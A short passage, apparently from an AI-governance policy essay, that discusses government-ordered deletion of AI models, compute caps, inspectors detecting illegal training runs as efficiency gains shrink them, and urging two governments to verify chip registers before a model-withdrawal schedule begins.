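Only the first row describes deletion by itself. A government that ordered deletion without a cap would destroy a business worth billions, and the company could legally start training a replacement the same day. The rows with a cap assume that inspectors would detect a large illegal run. Detection gets harder with time because the run shrinks. If *g* is 3, then two years from now the 58-day run would take about six days on the same chips.

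The two governments should therefore have their chip registers checked and inspectors stationed at the large data centres before the withdrawal calendar starts. Otherwise, each side would give up its best model before it could tell whether the other was training a new one.
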